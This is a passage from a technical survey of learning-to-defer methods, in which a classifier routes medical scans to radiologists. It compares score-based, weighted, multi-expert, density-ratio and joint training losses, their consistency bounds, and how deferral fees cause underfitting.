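The two versions of the method set the predictor's score, $s_0$, differently. In the score-based version, $s_0$ is the predictor's highest class score, and training adjusts only the experts' scores around it. In the version with a separate rejector, $s_0$ is always zero. A flexible enough model can represent the same rules in either version. The separate rejector is more practical for a predictor behind an API because it needs only a record of whether the predictor's answers were right. The score-based version needs the class scores, but with them a small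 deferral model has the predictor's confidence built in.

With unlimited data, each option's softmax share is proportional to its expected weight. Suppose that in group B the general radiologist is 90% accurate with a fee of 0.05, and the specialist is 95% accurate with a fee of 0.15. The expected weights are 0.60 for the predictor, 0.85 for the general radiologist and 0.80 for the specialist. The general radiologist reads the scan because that option has the largest share, $0.85/2.25$ or about 38%.

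Fees can make the weights negative, but the analysis by Mao and colleagues requires weights of at least zero. For example, when an expert with a fee of 0.05 is wrong, its weight $1-c_j$ is −0.05. Adding the largest fee to every option's weight, including the predictor's, removes the negative values and leaves the best option unchanged.

For the logistic version, Mao and colleagues prove a bound with one term for each stage:

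$$\text{excess system loss}\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon_1}+\sqrt2\,\Big(1+\sum_j \bar c_j^{\max}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\sum_j \bar c_j^{\min}}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the predictor's excess cross-entropy from the first stage, $\varepsilon_2$ is the deferral rule's excess surrogate loss from the second, and $\bar c_j^{\max}$ and $\bar c_j^{\min}$ are upper and lower limits on the weight $1-c_j$. This form of the bound assumes that both model families contain the best possible solution. For a bought classifier, the first term is constant.

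In the most common case, an expert's cost is simply its error. The weight is then 0 whenever the expert is wrong, so the lower limit in the denominator is 0 and the bound is infinite. The proof contains a better bound just before its last step, where the second-stage term for a single input is $S\sqrt{2\Delta/S} = \sqrt{2S\Delta}$. Here $S$ is the total expected weight of all the options, and $\Delta$ is the excess surrogate loss at that input. Since $S$ is at most 1 plus the number of experts, the second-stage term for one expert is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}$, with no denominator. This version still proves that better training eventually leads to the best rule, but it is too loose to predict accuracy well. An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 allows up to 0.2 of excess system loss, or 20 extra errors per 100 cases.

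Earlier consistency proofs for cross-entropy relied on adjusting every option's score freely, but here the predictor's score is fixed. Mao and colleagues work with the softmax shares instead, because raising all the experts' scores lowers the predictor's share even though its score stays the same.

### The dispute over what counts as post-hoc

Mao and colleagues say their method is the first for a predictor that already exists. They write that Narasimhan and colleagues' approach corrects the losses used in joint training and does not apply to a predictor trained in the standard way. If this were true, a hospital that bought its classifier could not use the weighted loss.

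The claim is right about the first step of their procedure, which trains the predictor with a joint loss. They wanted to avoid the poor fit that a fee causes in joint training, and starting from a joint loss made sense for that.

The claim is wrong about the second step. Like the system loss, the weighted loss depends on the predictor only through its final answers, which any classifier provides. The formula for the optimal score holds for any base classifier, and Narasimhan and colleagues mention using class scores from any base classifier. They suggest building the deferral score by subtracting the predictor's highest class score from a new defer score, which would require access to the class scores. This design is optional, because any function of the scan can serve as $s(x)$.

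The disagreement affected which methods were compared in experiments. Mao and colleagues knew of no established baseline for their setting, so they compared systems with different numbers of experts and did not test the weighted loss. Soen and colleagues later compared their own method with confidence thresholding, Diff-01, MaxProb and the multi-expert loss, but not with the weighted loss.

### When a perfect deferral rule exists

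Ordinary consistency results assume a fully flexible model, but a hospital with a few hundred expert readings may have to use a simple one, such as a linear score. For such limited models, *realizable consistency* guarantees that minimising the surrogate leads to zero system loss whenever the chosen model family contains a solution with zero system loss.

Mao and colleagues prove realizable consistency for their 2023 losses under the assumption that each expert has a constant cost $\beta_j$, regardless of the case or the expert's answer. This assumption makes the theorem nearly trivial. If every $\beta_j$ is positive, each deferred case adds to the loss, so zero loss is possible only if the system never defers and the predictor is never wrong. If some $\beta_j$ is zero, deferring every case to that expert gives zero loss, because the expert's mistakes do not count. The proof considers only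 these two situations. A useful guarantee would cover a predictor that is wrong on some cases and an expert that is right on those cases but wrong on others, which requires a cost that depends on the expert's errors.

The losses behave differently in that situation because of how they treat cases where the predictor and the expert do equally well. With one expert and no fee, each combination of outcomes contributes to each loss as follows.

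| Predictor | Expert | Diff-01 target | Weighted loss: weights for deferring and keeping | Multi-expert loss: weights for deferring and keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

A case whose two weights are both 1 still influences training, because its loss is lowest at a score of zero and rises on either side. The multi-expert loss gives these weights when the predictor and the expert are both right, and the weighted loss does so when both are wrong. If each is 90% accurate, both are right on at least 80% of cases and both are wrong on at most 10%, so the multi-expert loss has far more of these uninformative cases.

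Examples that both the classifier and the expert get right can make a simple model fail. Suppose a single number $x$ describes each scan, and three kinds of scan are equally common. Only the classifier is right at $x=0$, only the radiologist is right at $x=1$, and both are right at $x=10$. Deferral is free, the score must be a straight line in $x$, and the system defers when the score is positive. A rising line that crosses zero at $x=0.5$ gives a perfect system. Minimising the multi-expert loss instead gives scores of about −0.12, −0.09 and 0.10 at the three points, so the system doesn't defer the scans at $x=1$ and gets a third of all scans wrong. The scans at $x=10$ cause the failure, because the loss penalises scores far from zero there, and a steep line would produce such scores. Diff-01 fails for the same reason, with a score of −0.04 at $x=1$. The weighted loss gives the scans at $x=10$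 no weight, so a steep enough line that crosses zero at $x=0.5$ brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) acknowledge that the 2023 guarantee "does not extend to cost functions of interest", meaning costs based on classification error. They propose new losses for such costs. When the only options are the predictor and one expert, their loss is

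$$c_1\cdot\varphi(s_2-s_1)+c_2\cdot\varphi(s_1-s_2)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of using the predictor and the expert. With $s=s_2-s_1$, this is the weighted loss of Narasimhan and colleagues. The 2025 paper therefore adds guarantees for a formula that already existed. It proves that the loss is realizable-consistent for any model family that allows rescaling of the scores, and it gives a bound that applies to limited families as well as to unlimited ones. The result also undermines the 2023 objection, since the same formula now serves for a predictor trained in the standard way.

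With three or more options, the 2025 guarantees need a strong assumption. When costs equal classification error, it requires that at most one option be right on any case. The weight for option $j$ is the sum of the other options' costs, minus the number of options, plus 2. If the classifier and two radiologists all read a scan correctly, every weight is $0-3+2=-1$, and training lowers the loss by pushing the softmax shares towards zero, which makes no sense as an objective. Competent readers agree on most scans, so the guarantee does not cover an ordinary hospital. In their two-stage experiments, Mao, Mohri and Zhong used three experts with separate sets of classes, and they list overlapping expertise as future work.

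### Density ratios

Soen and colleagues instead ask how the mix of cases would have to change for a model to do well on it. They look for a new mix that gives the predictor a low average loss, with a penalty for moving away from the real mix, and do the same for the expert. A scan that is much more common in the expert's new mix than in the predictor's is a good candidate for deferral, so the rule defers when the ratio of the scan's density in the predictor's mix to its density in the expert's is below a cutoff.

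With the standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution gives each case the weight $e^{-\text{loss}/\gamma}$, where the *temperature* $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights respond to the loss. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and $\gamma=0.5$, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong answer has weight $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14.

The developer doesn't need to estimate the two densities separately. A classifier that learns to tell samples of one mix from samples of the other also learns the ratio between them. Soen and colleagues use this standard fact to obtain the loss

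$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\ell_h/\gamma}\cdot\lambda_{+}(s(X))+e^{-\ell_M/\gamma_M}\cdot\lambda_{-}(s(X))\Big]$$

Here $\ell_h$ and $\ell_M$ are the losses of the predictor and the expert on the case. As the score increases, $\lambda_+$ falls and $\lambda_-$ rises. Good answers from the predictor therefore raise the score, and good answers from the expert lower it. The system defers when the score is below a cutoff, so the developer does not need to compute the ratio.

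For right-or-wrong losses and equal temperatures, this is close to the multi-expert loss with one expert and no fee. If $\lambda$ is the logistic loss, the only differences are an overall scale and a constant that the exponential adds to both weights. The density-ratio method has an advantage when the loss is graded. Soen and colleagues ran their main experiments with losses based on the predicted probabilities, which penalize high-confidence errors more than low-confidence ones.

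There is also a direct link to Diff-01. Soen and colleagues show that, for right-or-wrong losses and a squared $\lambda$, the optimal score as the temperature approaches zero is equivalent to

$$\frac{p(x)-q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The numerator is the Diff-01 average with the sign reversed, so both methods identify the same party as better. They may rank cases differently, however, because the denominator makes this score relative. In group B the score is $-0.3/1.5=-0.20$. On a harder kind of scan where the predictor is 20% accurate and the expert 40%, it is $-0.2/0.6$, or about −0.33. If the deferral budget fell, the rule would therefore stop deferring group B before the harder scans, although deferring group B prevents more errors. The order is the same at $\gamma=0.5$, where the density ratios are about 0.72 for group B and 0.64 for the harder scans. At very high temperatures the ranking approaches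 the correct one, but right and wrong answers then have nearly equal weights, which makes the difference hard to learn from limited data.

The consistency results depend on whether the loss is averaged before or after taking the exponential. Ideally, the method would average the loss over all possible outcomes for a given scan and then take the exponential. For right-or-wrong losses, the resulting ratio is $e^{-(q(x)-p(x))/\gamma}$, and a cutoff of $e^{-c/\gamma}$ reproduces the best rule for any fee. But the hospital has only one true label for each scan, so it cannot compute the average first. The loss above instead takes the exponential for each case and then averages, which is easy to estimate but gives a different answer when outcomes vary.

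Theorem 4.4 of Soen and colleagues bounds the effect of this compromise for any bounded loss with equal temperatures. Up to constants, the excess system loss is at most the square root of a sum. The sum contains the excess training loss, which can go to zero, and a gap between the two orders of averaging, which training cannot remove. The gap is zero if the scan determines both parties' losses. It is generally positive if the true label is uncertain given the scan or if radiologists disagree about it. The theorem therefore does not establish consistency in general, as Soen and colleagues acknowledge.

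Theorem 4.5 removes the gap, but only for right-or-wrong losses and one fee at a time. The reason is that the expected weight of a party is then a linear function of its accuracy, so a suitable choice of temperatures and cutoff makes the density-ratio rule identical to the best rule. Matching the two rules gives the condition

$$\frac{1}{e^{1/\gamma}-1}=c+\frac{1}{e^{1/\gamma_M}-1}$$

With no fee, the two temperatures are equal and the cutoff on the ratio is 1. With a fee of 0.05 and an expert temperature of 0.5, the predictor's temperature must be about 0.57 and the cutoff about 0.96. Changing the fee requires a different pair of temperatures, which changes the training weights. The main experiments use equal temperatures of 0.5, mostly graded losses, and a varying cutoff, so neither theorem guarantees that the resulting deferral rules are optimal along the whole deferral curve.

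### Moving the cutoff or training again

When a radiologist is on leave, a hospital can review fewer cases, so the deferral fee that matches its capacity changes. Whether the hospital can adjust by moving the cutoff on the deferral score depends on what quantity the score approximates.

| Training method, with one expert | What the ideal score represents | Way to reach the best rule for a new fee |
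|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | $q-p$ | Move the cutoff |
| MaxProb | The expert's confidence, for comparison with the predictor's | Move the cutoff, if both confidences are accurate |
| Weighted loss | $(1-p)/(2-p-q+c)$ | Train again |
| Multi-expert loss | $(q-c)/(p+q-c)$ | Train again |
| Density-ratio loss, right-or-wrong losses | A ratio of weighted accuracies | Train again with new temperatures |

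With the weighted loss, adjusting the cutoff for a new fee after training can defer the wrong cases. Suppose the hospital trains with no fee, and group B has a score of $0.4/0.5=0.80$. On another kind of scan, the predictor is 90% accurate and the expert 99%, so the score is $0.10/0.11$, or about 0.91. If the fee rises to 0.15, the best rule defers group B, where the gain is 0.30, and keeps the other scans, where it is 0.09. Raising the cutoff to 0.85 instead keeps group B and defers the other scans. The original cutoff is correct for the fee used in training, but the score ranks cases by the ratio of costs rather than the difference.

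The error disappears if the expert's cost is the same for every case, because the ratio and the difference then rank cases identically. It may also be small when the expert's accuracy varies little. This partly supports the common practice of moving the cutoff for any score, but the practice is riskiest with a specialist expert, which is also when learning a rule can help most.

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the expert's error rate $\epsilon(x)$ instead of learning the decision directly. Their rule defers when the predictor's estimated error is at least $\epsilon(x)+c$. The fee $c$ enters only in this comparison, so the estimates don't need retraining when the fee changes. In their version, a single network learns the class probabilities and the expert's error rate together, but the rule works with any pair of estimates. They prove that its excess loss is at most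 a weighted sum of the errors in the two estimates. A hospital with a fixed classifier could estimate the classifier's error from its reported probabilities. If the classifier returns only labels, the hospital could train a second small model to estimate the error from the record of right and wrong answers.

Estimating two error rates is harder than learning which one is larger. Narasimhan and colleagues found that this hurt the two-estimate rule on synthetic data where a linear model could not represent the class probabilities. But on their image benchmarks, the two-estimate rule did slightly better than the weighted loss.

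Retraining for a new fee also takes fairly little work. The deferral model is usually small, and no new expert readings are needed because the same past cases can be reused with different weights. In their synthetic experiment, Narasimhan and colleagues used 11 fees between 0 and 0.50. Retraining is most inconvenient for a hospital that has a cap on consultations instead of a known fee. It has to train at several fees to find one that produces the right deferral rate, whereas with Diff-01 it can read the cutoff from the scores of recent scans.

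### Regression, several tasks and several experts per case

All of these methods compare the losses of two or more parties, so they extend beyond class labels. In regression, the developer can replace right-or-wrong costs with squared errors. If a model's estimate of a patient's hospital stay is off by 3 days and a physician's by 1 day, the squared errors are 9 and 1, and the equivalent of the Diff-01 target is 8. The weights $1-c_j$ in the multi-expert loss require costs between 0 and 1, so the developer has to rescale such errors first. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* covers tasks that combine classification and regression, such as object detection, where an answer consists of a class and the position of a box. Each party's cost then combines its errors on both parts, and the developer must decide how many pixels of misplacement are as bad as a wrong class.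 Top-k deferral sends a case to the $k$ experts with the highest scores and combines their answers, for example by a vote. Choosing several experts raises a problem that choosing one does not, because the three most accurate radiologists for a scan may all make the same mistake, and a group whose members are individually less accurate but make more varied errors could give a better vote.

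## What theory says is lost, and gained, by fixing the predictor first

A second-stage loss can find the best deferral rule for the predictor a hospital already has, but it cannot show whether a different predictor would have allowed a better system. Theoretical work has addressed how much accuracy can be lost by fixing the predictor first, and what a developer gains from doing so.

### Choosing which cases to get wrong

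Suppose a classifier can only give every scan the same label. Of the scans, 49% are healthy (label 0) and 51% show disease (label 1). The radiologist is always right on the diseased scans and always wrong on the healthy ones. Deferral carries no penalty, and the deferral rule can separate the two groups.

A developer who trains the predictor alone gets one that always predicts label 1, because that is wrong on only 49% of scans. The predictor and the radiologist are then both right on every diseased scan and wrong on every healthy one, so the error stays at 49% whatever the deferral rule does. Joint training instead produces a predictor that always predicts label 0, which is slightly worse on its own, and a rule that defers the diseased scans to the radiologist, so the system makes no errors.

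The example is artificial. The predictor always answers "healthy" and the radiologist always answers "disease", so the deferral rule alone determines each diagnosis. A hospital with a model that could do this would use it as the classifier.

The same problem can arise with less extreme models. For example, suppose four kinds of scan lie at the corners of a square, with the two diseased kinds at opposite corners. A straight line can classify any three kinds correctly, but never all four. A line trained alone misclassifies the rarest kind. If the radiologist also misreads that kind, and only that kind, no deferral rule can correct the errors, which make up nearly a quarter of all scans when the four kinds are almost equally common. Joint training would choose a line that misclassifies a kind the radiologist reads correctly, and defer those scans to the radiologist.

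### How large the gap can be

Both examples follow a construction in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022). The paper bounds the difference in error between two-stage learning and joint training for problems with two labels, assuming unlimited data and perfect training.

Their bound depends on the *VC dimension* of a model family, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. A classifier that gives every scan the same label has a VC dimension of 1, since it can give one scan either label but cannot give two scans different labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. Let $d(\mathcal H)$ be the VC dimension of the predictor's family and $d(\mathcal R)$ that of the deferral rule's. Theorem 1 of Charusaie and colleagues is

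$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal H)+1}\le\Delta\le\frac{d(\mathcal R)}{d(\mathcal H)}$$

Each pair of families with the given VC dimensions has a worst-case gap, which is the largest gap that any choice of data and expert can produce. $\Delta$ is the smallest worst-case gap over all pairs with those dimensions.

For the constant-label classifier, the lower bound is 1/2. The gap of 0.49 is close to this, and a split of 49.9% to 50.1% would come closer. For straight lines the bound is 1/4, which the four-corner example approaches. The general proof uses $d(\mathcal H)+1$ kinds of scan, and the predictor can get all but one of them right. The proof also assumes that the deferral rule's VC dimension is at least 2, so that the rule can defer one kind of scan and keep another.

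Charusaie and colleagues state the lower bound for every pair of families, but their proof assumes that the predictor can match any $d(\mathcal H)$ of the chosen labels, which some families cannot do. One example is the family of classifiers that call every scan healthy except one, which they can label either way. This family also has a VC dimension of 1, but fixing the predictor first loses nothing, because getting that one scan right never requires an error elsewhere. Since $\Delta$ is defined by the most favourable families, this example contradicts the lower bound as stated. The construction works for linear classifiers, which have to trade errors on some scans for errors on others.

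The upper bound applies to the best choice of families. Charusaie and colleagues prove it for one specially chosen pair, and other pairs can have a much larger gap. Suppose the constant-label classifier could also memorise the labels of 99 particular scans. Its VC dimension would rise to 100, and with a deferral rule of VC dimension 2 the upper bound would be 0.02. But if none of those 99 scans came up again, the gap would still be 0.49. A hospital therefore cannot treat $d(\mathcal R)/d(\mathcal H)$ for its own models as a guarantee.

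### When fixing the predictor costs nothing

The gap disappears if the predictor gives the most probable label for every scan. Such a predictor has the lowest possible error on each scan, so it also has the lowest possible error on any set of scans the deferral rule leaves to it. Charusaie and colleagues prove that some deferral rule then makes the predictor and rule together as good as any pair that joint training could find. The expert may still be better on many scans, but knowing which ones would not change how the developer trains the predictor.

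This explains why the two-stage consistency bound that Mao and colleagues proved in 2023 does not contradict the constant-label example. In its full form, the bound adds a *minimizability gap* to each stage. The gap is the lowest average loss that a single model in the family can achieve, minus the lowest average loss possible if the developer could pick a different model for every scan. It is zero when the family contains the best possible predictor.

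In the constant-label example, the best single model gives every scan a 51% probability of disease, and its average cross-entropy is 0.693. Picking a model separately for each scan would reduce the cross-entropy to zero, so the first-stage gap is 0.693. The bound allows an excess system loss of $\sqrt{2\times0.693}$, or about 1.18. Since the system loss without a fee cannot exceed 1, the bound gives no information.

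Even a classifier from a very flexible family can be suboptimal for the hospital that buys it, because the vendor trained it on other patients. Okati and colleagues extend their condition on the slope of the loss to any predictor, however it was trained. If the average slope over the cases that the best deferral rule keeps is not zero, different parameters would give a better system. A vendor's classifier will almost always meet this condition at a new hospital, because the vendor did not fit it to the scans that the hospital's rule keeps. But the improvement may be tiny, and the hospital would need access to the weights to make it.

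### Whether joint training finds the better pair

The gap theorem compares two-stage learning with a joint method that minimises the true error exactly. Practical joint methods minimise a different objective, and some of them do no better than two-stage learning on the constant-label example. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a loss that succeeds on this example. The results below assume unlimited data and a defer score that can take any value on each scan.

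| Training method | Predictor's label | System error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage learning | 1 | 49% |
| Mozannar and Sontag's joint loss | 1 | 49% |
| The same loss with less weight on cases the expert gets right | 0 | 0% |
| Alternating training with squared error | 0 | 0% |
| The 2023 joint loss | 0 | 0% |

Mozannar and Sontag's loss fails because it trains the predictor on every case, including the deferred ones. To see this, let $s$ be the probability on "defer" and $q_y$ the true label's share of the remaining probability, so that $p_y=q_y(1-s)$. The loss becomes

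$$-\log q_y-\log(1-s)-\mathbf 1\{M=Y\}\cdot\log s$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy of a classifier trained alone. The other two involve only the defer score. If that score can vary freely, minimizing the loss gives the same class probabilities as two-stage learning, whatever the expert does. Joint training with this loss can change the predictor only when the scores constrain one another, for example because they share network layers.

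Mozannar and Sontag also proposed a version that multiplies $-\log p_y$ by a factor $\alpha$ on cases that the expert gets right. With $\alpha=0.9$, the diseased scans in the example have a total weight of $0.9\times0.51=0.459$ and the healthy scans have 0.49, so the predictor switches to label 0 and the system makes no errors. The developer has to choose $\alpha$ by trying several values on validation cases.

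Okati and colleagues train a predictor on all cases, defer those where the expert's loss is furthest below the predictor's, retrain the predictor on the rest, and repeat. With squared error, the first predictor in the example outputs 0.51. Its loss on a diseased scan is $0.49^2$, or about 0.24, and the radiologist's is 0, so the method defers the diseased scans if the cap on deferral allows it. Retraining on the healthy scans then brings the output to 0. If the loss counted only whether an answer was right or wrong, the method would stop at the first step, because the radiologist has no advantage over a predictor that always answers "disease".

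Okati and colleagues prove that under mild conditions each round lowers the system's loss. For convex losses, they also bound the final distance from the best system by

$$\frac{4G^2\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2(1-b)^2}$$

where $G$ limits the slope of the loss, $\Lambda_{\min}$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$ limit its curvature, and $b$ is the cap on deferral. More rounds do not reduce this bound, and it can be very loose. For a single output between 0 and 1 with squared error, it equals $8/(1-b)^2$, although the loss itself never exceeds 1.

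The 2023 loss of Mozannar and colleagues is, apart from a constant factor,

$$-\log\big(p_y+\mathbf 1\{M=Y\}\cdot p_\perp\big)$$

When the expert is right, the loss counts probability on the true label and probability on "defer" equally, so it does not penalize deferring a case that the expert can handle. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this loss is realizable-consistent for linear models and other families whose scores can be rescaled. They could not establish whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense.

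A small calculation shows that it is not, at least when the expert knows something the scan does not show. Suppose a scan is compatible with two diagnoses, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a radiologist who has read the patient's history is right 65% of the time whichever diagnosis is true. The system should defer. But at the minimum of the loss, the probabilities are about 0.447 and 0.264 for the diagnoses and 0.289 for "defer", so the system makes the diagnosis itself.

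Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, introduced a broader family of losses to obtain both properties. Its simplest member replaces the logarithm with a straight line:

$$1-p_y-\mathbf 1\{M=Y\}\cdot p_\perp$$

Averaged over cases like $x$, this loss equals 1 minus the sum of each option's probability multiplied by its chance of being right. It is lowest when all the probability is on the option most likely to be right, so the system defers in the example with two diagnoses. However, its slope is close to zero when the right option has a very small probability, which can make training slow to correct confident mistakes. In 2025, Mao and colleagues published an extension of the family to several experts, with a realizable-consistency guarantee that covers the straight line but not the logarithm.

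### The difficulty of searching for both at once

A loss can have the right minimum and still be hard to minimise. Mozannar and colleagues study the simplest version of the problem, with two labels, a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule. They assume that some pair of this kind makes no errors. They prove that even then, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with an error below $1/2-\epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$, where 1/2 is the error from guessing. NP = RP would mean that randomised algorithms could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most complexity theorists doubt.

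The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. Suppose a scan shows disease exactly when it lies on the positive side of two flat boundaries, and an expert always answers "healthy". A perfect system can defer every scan on the negative side of one boundary, where "healthy" is correct, and have the classifier use the other boundary to label the rest. An algorithm that could find good deferral systems would therefore also find good approximations to the two boundaries, which is hard even if the approximation only has to be slightly better than guessing.

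Fixing one part makes the problem much easier. If the hospital already had the right classifier, the rule's boundary would have to separate the scans that only the classifier gets right from those that only the radiologist gets right. Finding such a boundary is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. Another advantage of two-stage learning, according to Charusaie and colleagues, is that both stages are classification problems, for which developers have good tools.

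The theorem rules out a convex joint loss that is easy to minimise and always finds the perfect linear pair. It also rules out an efficient two-stage method that always finds this pair, so it does not show that two-stage learning finds better systems. The 2023 loss is not convex, so gradient training may settle at a poor solution, although Mozannar and colleagues report that it reached zero training error in their tests with linear models.

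They also give an exact method, a mixed-integer linear program that directly minimises the number of errors on the training cases. Two yes-or-no variables for each case record whether the classifier is wrong and whether the rule defers. The program can cap deferral with one more constraint, but it becomes too slow for large datasets.

Mozannar and colleagues tested these methods on synthetic data with 30 features, for which a linear predictor and a linear deferral rule could together reach zero error. The exact method and the 2023 loss came close to this, but Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the alternating method and a two-stage comparison of confidences did not. On noisier data with 1,000 cases, where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, the error was 11.2% for the exact method, 17.8% for the 2023 loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method. Joint training therefore had an advantage in principle,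 but most joint methods of the time did not deliver it in practice.

### Training on cases without expert answers

Two-stage learning needs expert answers only to train the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues analyse this advantage for a dataset in which $n_l$ cases include expert answers and $n_u$ do not. They compare two-stage learning, which trains the predictor on the $n_u$ cases and the deferral rule on the $n_l$ cases, with joint training, which uses only the $n_l$ cases.

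Their Proposition 1 bounds the excess error of each method. The two bounds have similar terms for the deferral rule, which depend on $n_l$, and differ mainly in the predictor's term, $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal H)$. This is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictor's family can fit random labels on $n$ cases. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n=n_l$ for joint training and $n=n_u$ for two-stage learning. If a hospital has 100,000 labelled scans without radiologists' answers ($n_u$) and 1,000 with them ($n_l$), the predictor's term is about ten times smaller for two-stage learning.

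The extra scans do not help the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues note that the number of expert answers needed to reach a given error grows at the same rate for both methods, roughly as the inverse square of that error.

The proposition also assumes that the predictor's family contains the best possible classifier, and under that condition fixing the predictor first loses nothing. It does not cover the harder choice a developer faces with a limited model, where two-stage learning has more data but may lose accuracy on the wrong cases. More data cannot help in the constant-label example, because the predictor would choose label 1 however many scans it was trained on.

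Joint training can use the additional scans too. A developer can first train the predictor on all the labelled cases, then train it jointly with the deferral rule on those with expert answers. Charusaie and colleagues found that this helped in tests on images, though two-stage learning still did better when expert answers were scarce.

They also propose first learning to predict the expert's mistakes, then using those predictions to fill in for missing expert answers while training the predictor and the rule together. By choosing which cases to show the expert, their algorithm can reach an error of $\epsilon$ with a number of expert answers that grows only as a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. This requires that a perfect pair of predictor and rule exist and that the input alone determine when the expert is wrong. The second condition fails for radiologists who sometimes disagree with their own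 earlier readings.

### How a fee weakens joint training

Adding a cost for deferral causes a different problem for joint losses. Narasimhan and colleagues found that this cost can prevent the predictor from fitting even its training data, and traced the problem to how Mozannar and Sontag's loss turns costs into weights.

With a fee $c$, the largest penalty is $1+c$, for deferring to an expert who is wrong. The loss weights each option in proportion to how far its penalty falls below this maximum.

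| Option | Cost | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The true label | 0 | $1+c$ |
| Any other label | 1 | $c$ |
| Defer, expert right | $c$ | 1 |
| Defer, expert wrong | $1+c$ | 0 |

Every wrong label has a weight of $c$, because a wrong answer from the predictor is still cheaper than a wrong answer from the expert. With $K$ classes, the loss for one case is

$$-(1+c)\log p_y-c\sum_{y'\neq y}\log p_{y'}-\mathbf 1\{M=Y\}\cdot\log p_\perp$$

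The middle term rewards the predictor for putting probability on every wrong label. This is a form of *label smoothing*, which spreads some of the training target over all classes to discourage overconfidence. Developers normally use only a small amount of smoothing.

At the minimum, each option's probability is proportional to its expected weight. For a scan that the expert always gets wrong, the probability of label $y'$ is therefore

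$$p_{y'}=\frac{\Pr(Y=y'\mid x)+c}{1+Kc}$$

With 100 classes, a fee of 0.2 and a scan whose true label is certain, the denominator is $1+100\times0.2=21$. The true label has probability $1.2/21$, about 0.057, and each other label has $0.2/21$, about 0.0095. Together, the 99 wrong labels have 94% of the probability. Without a fee, the true label would have a probability of 1.

The true label still ranks first, so the loss remains consistent. But its lead over each competitor is only 0.048, and that lead shrinks as the number of classes grows; with 1,000 classes it would be about 0.005. A model trained on limited data can easily rank a wrong label first. When Narasimhan and colleagues raised the fee on a 100-class image benchmark, accuracy fell even on the training images.

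Mozannar and Sontag's original version adjusts the largest cost for each case, which removes the smoothing when the expert is right. The smoothing remains when the expert is wrong, which is when an accurate predictor matters most.

In this original version, the size of the effect therefore depends on how often the expert is wrong. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, derive a general formula for the true label's lead. The loss divides it by

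$$1+(1-c)\,q(x)+Kc\,(1-q(x))$$

where $q(x)$ is the expert's accuracy. With 100 classes, a fee of 0.05 and an expert who is 90% accurate, the divisor is about 2.4. It would be 1.9 with no fee, so a small fee and a good expert do little additional harm. A fee of 0.2 with an expert who is 50% accurate gives a divisor of 11.4.

Label smoothing is a less complete explanation for the one-versus-all loss, which trains a separate yes-or-no score for each label. When Narasimhan and colleagues extended this loss to include a fee $c$, the ideal score for label $y'$ became $(\Pr(Y=y'\mid x)+c)/(1+c)$. With a fee of 0.2, a label that is certain to be correct scores 1 and every other label scores about 0.17, however many classes there are. They observed similar underfitting with this loss, but a shrinking lead for the true label at the loss's minimum cannot be the cause.

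Two-stage learning avoids the problem because the fee appears only in the deferral rule's loss. A high fee can make that rule harder to learn, but it cannot make the predictor worse, because the predictor is already fixed. This is why Narasimhan and colleagues leave the fee out until the second stage.

### Joint losses that avoid the smoothing

Liu and colleagues wanted to keep joint training and avoid a separate step for the deferral rule. They observe that the best decision only requires comparing the expert with the most probable label, so there is no need to add weight to all the others. Their loss replaces the smoothing term with a single term for the label that the predictor currently ranks first:

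$$\Psi(y)+c\cdot\mathbf 1\{M\neq Y\}\cdot\min_{y'}\Psi(y')+(1-c)\cdot\mathbf 1\{M=Y\}\cdot\Psi(\perp)$$

Here $\Psi(y)$ is an ordinary classification loss, such as cross-entropy, with $y$ as the target. For the scan with 100 classes and a fee of 0.2, the true label's probability at the minimum is now 1 instead of 0.057, and it no longer depends on the number of classes.

Liu and colleagues prove consistency for three choices of $\Psi$. The guarantee applies to the minimum of the loss, but the term for the top-ranked label generally makes the loss non-convex. Early in training, that label may be wrong, and minimizing the term then increases the predictor's confidence in it.

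The straight-line loss from the family that Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced also has no term for the wrong labels. With a fee $c$, it becomes $1-p_y-(\mathbf 1\{M=Y\}-c)\cdot p_\perp$. On average, the fee lowers the value of deferring from $q(x)$ to $q(x)-c$, so minimizing the loss still gives the best decision.

Having several experts can cause underfitting even when there is no penalty for deferring. The usual joint loss adds a term for each correct expert, so at the minimum, each label's probability is its true probability divided by 1 plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. With ten experts, each 90% accurate, a label that is certain to be correct gets a probability of only 0.1. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this on ImageNet in *When More Experts Hurt* by adding experts on different groups of dog breeds. The accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell, even though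 the best available expert could only improve.

They first considered keeping only the expert with the highest current score. The loss would then jump whenever the top score passed from an expert who was right on a case to one who was wrong, which makes gradient training unreliable. Their final loss, PiCCE, keeps only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. At most one expert then adds a term for each case, so the divisor never exceeds 2, and a label that is certain keeps a probability of at least 0.5. They prove that PiCCE is consistent.

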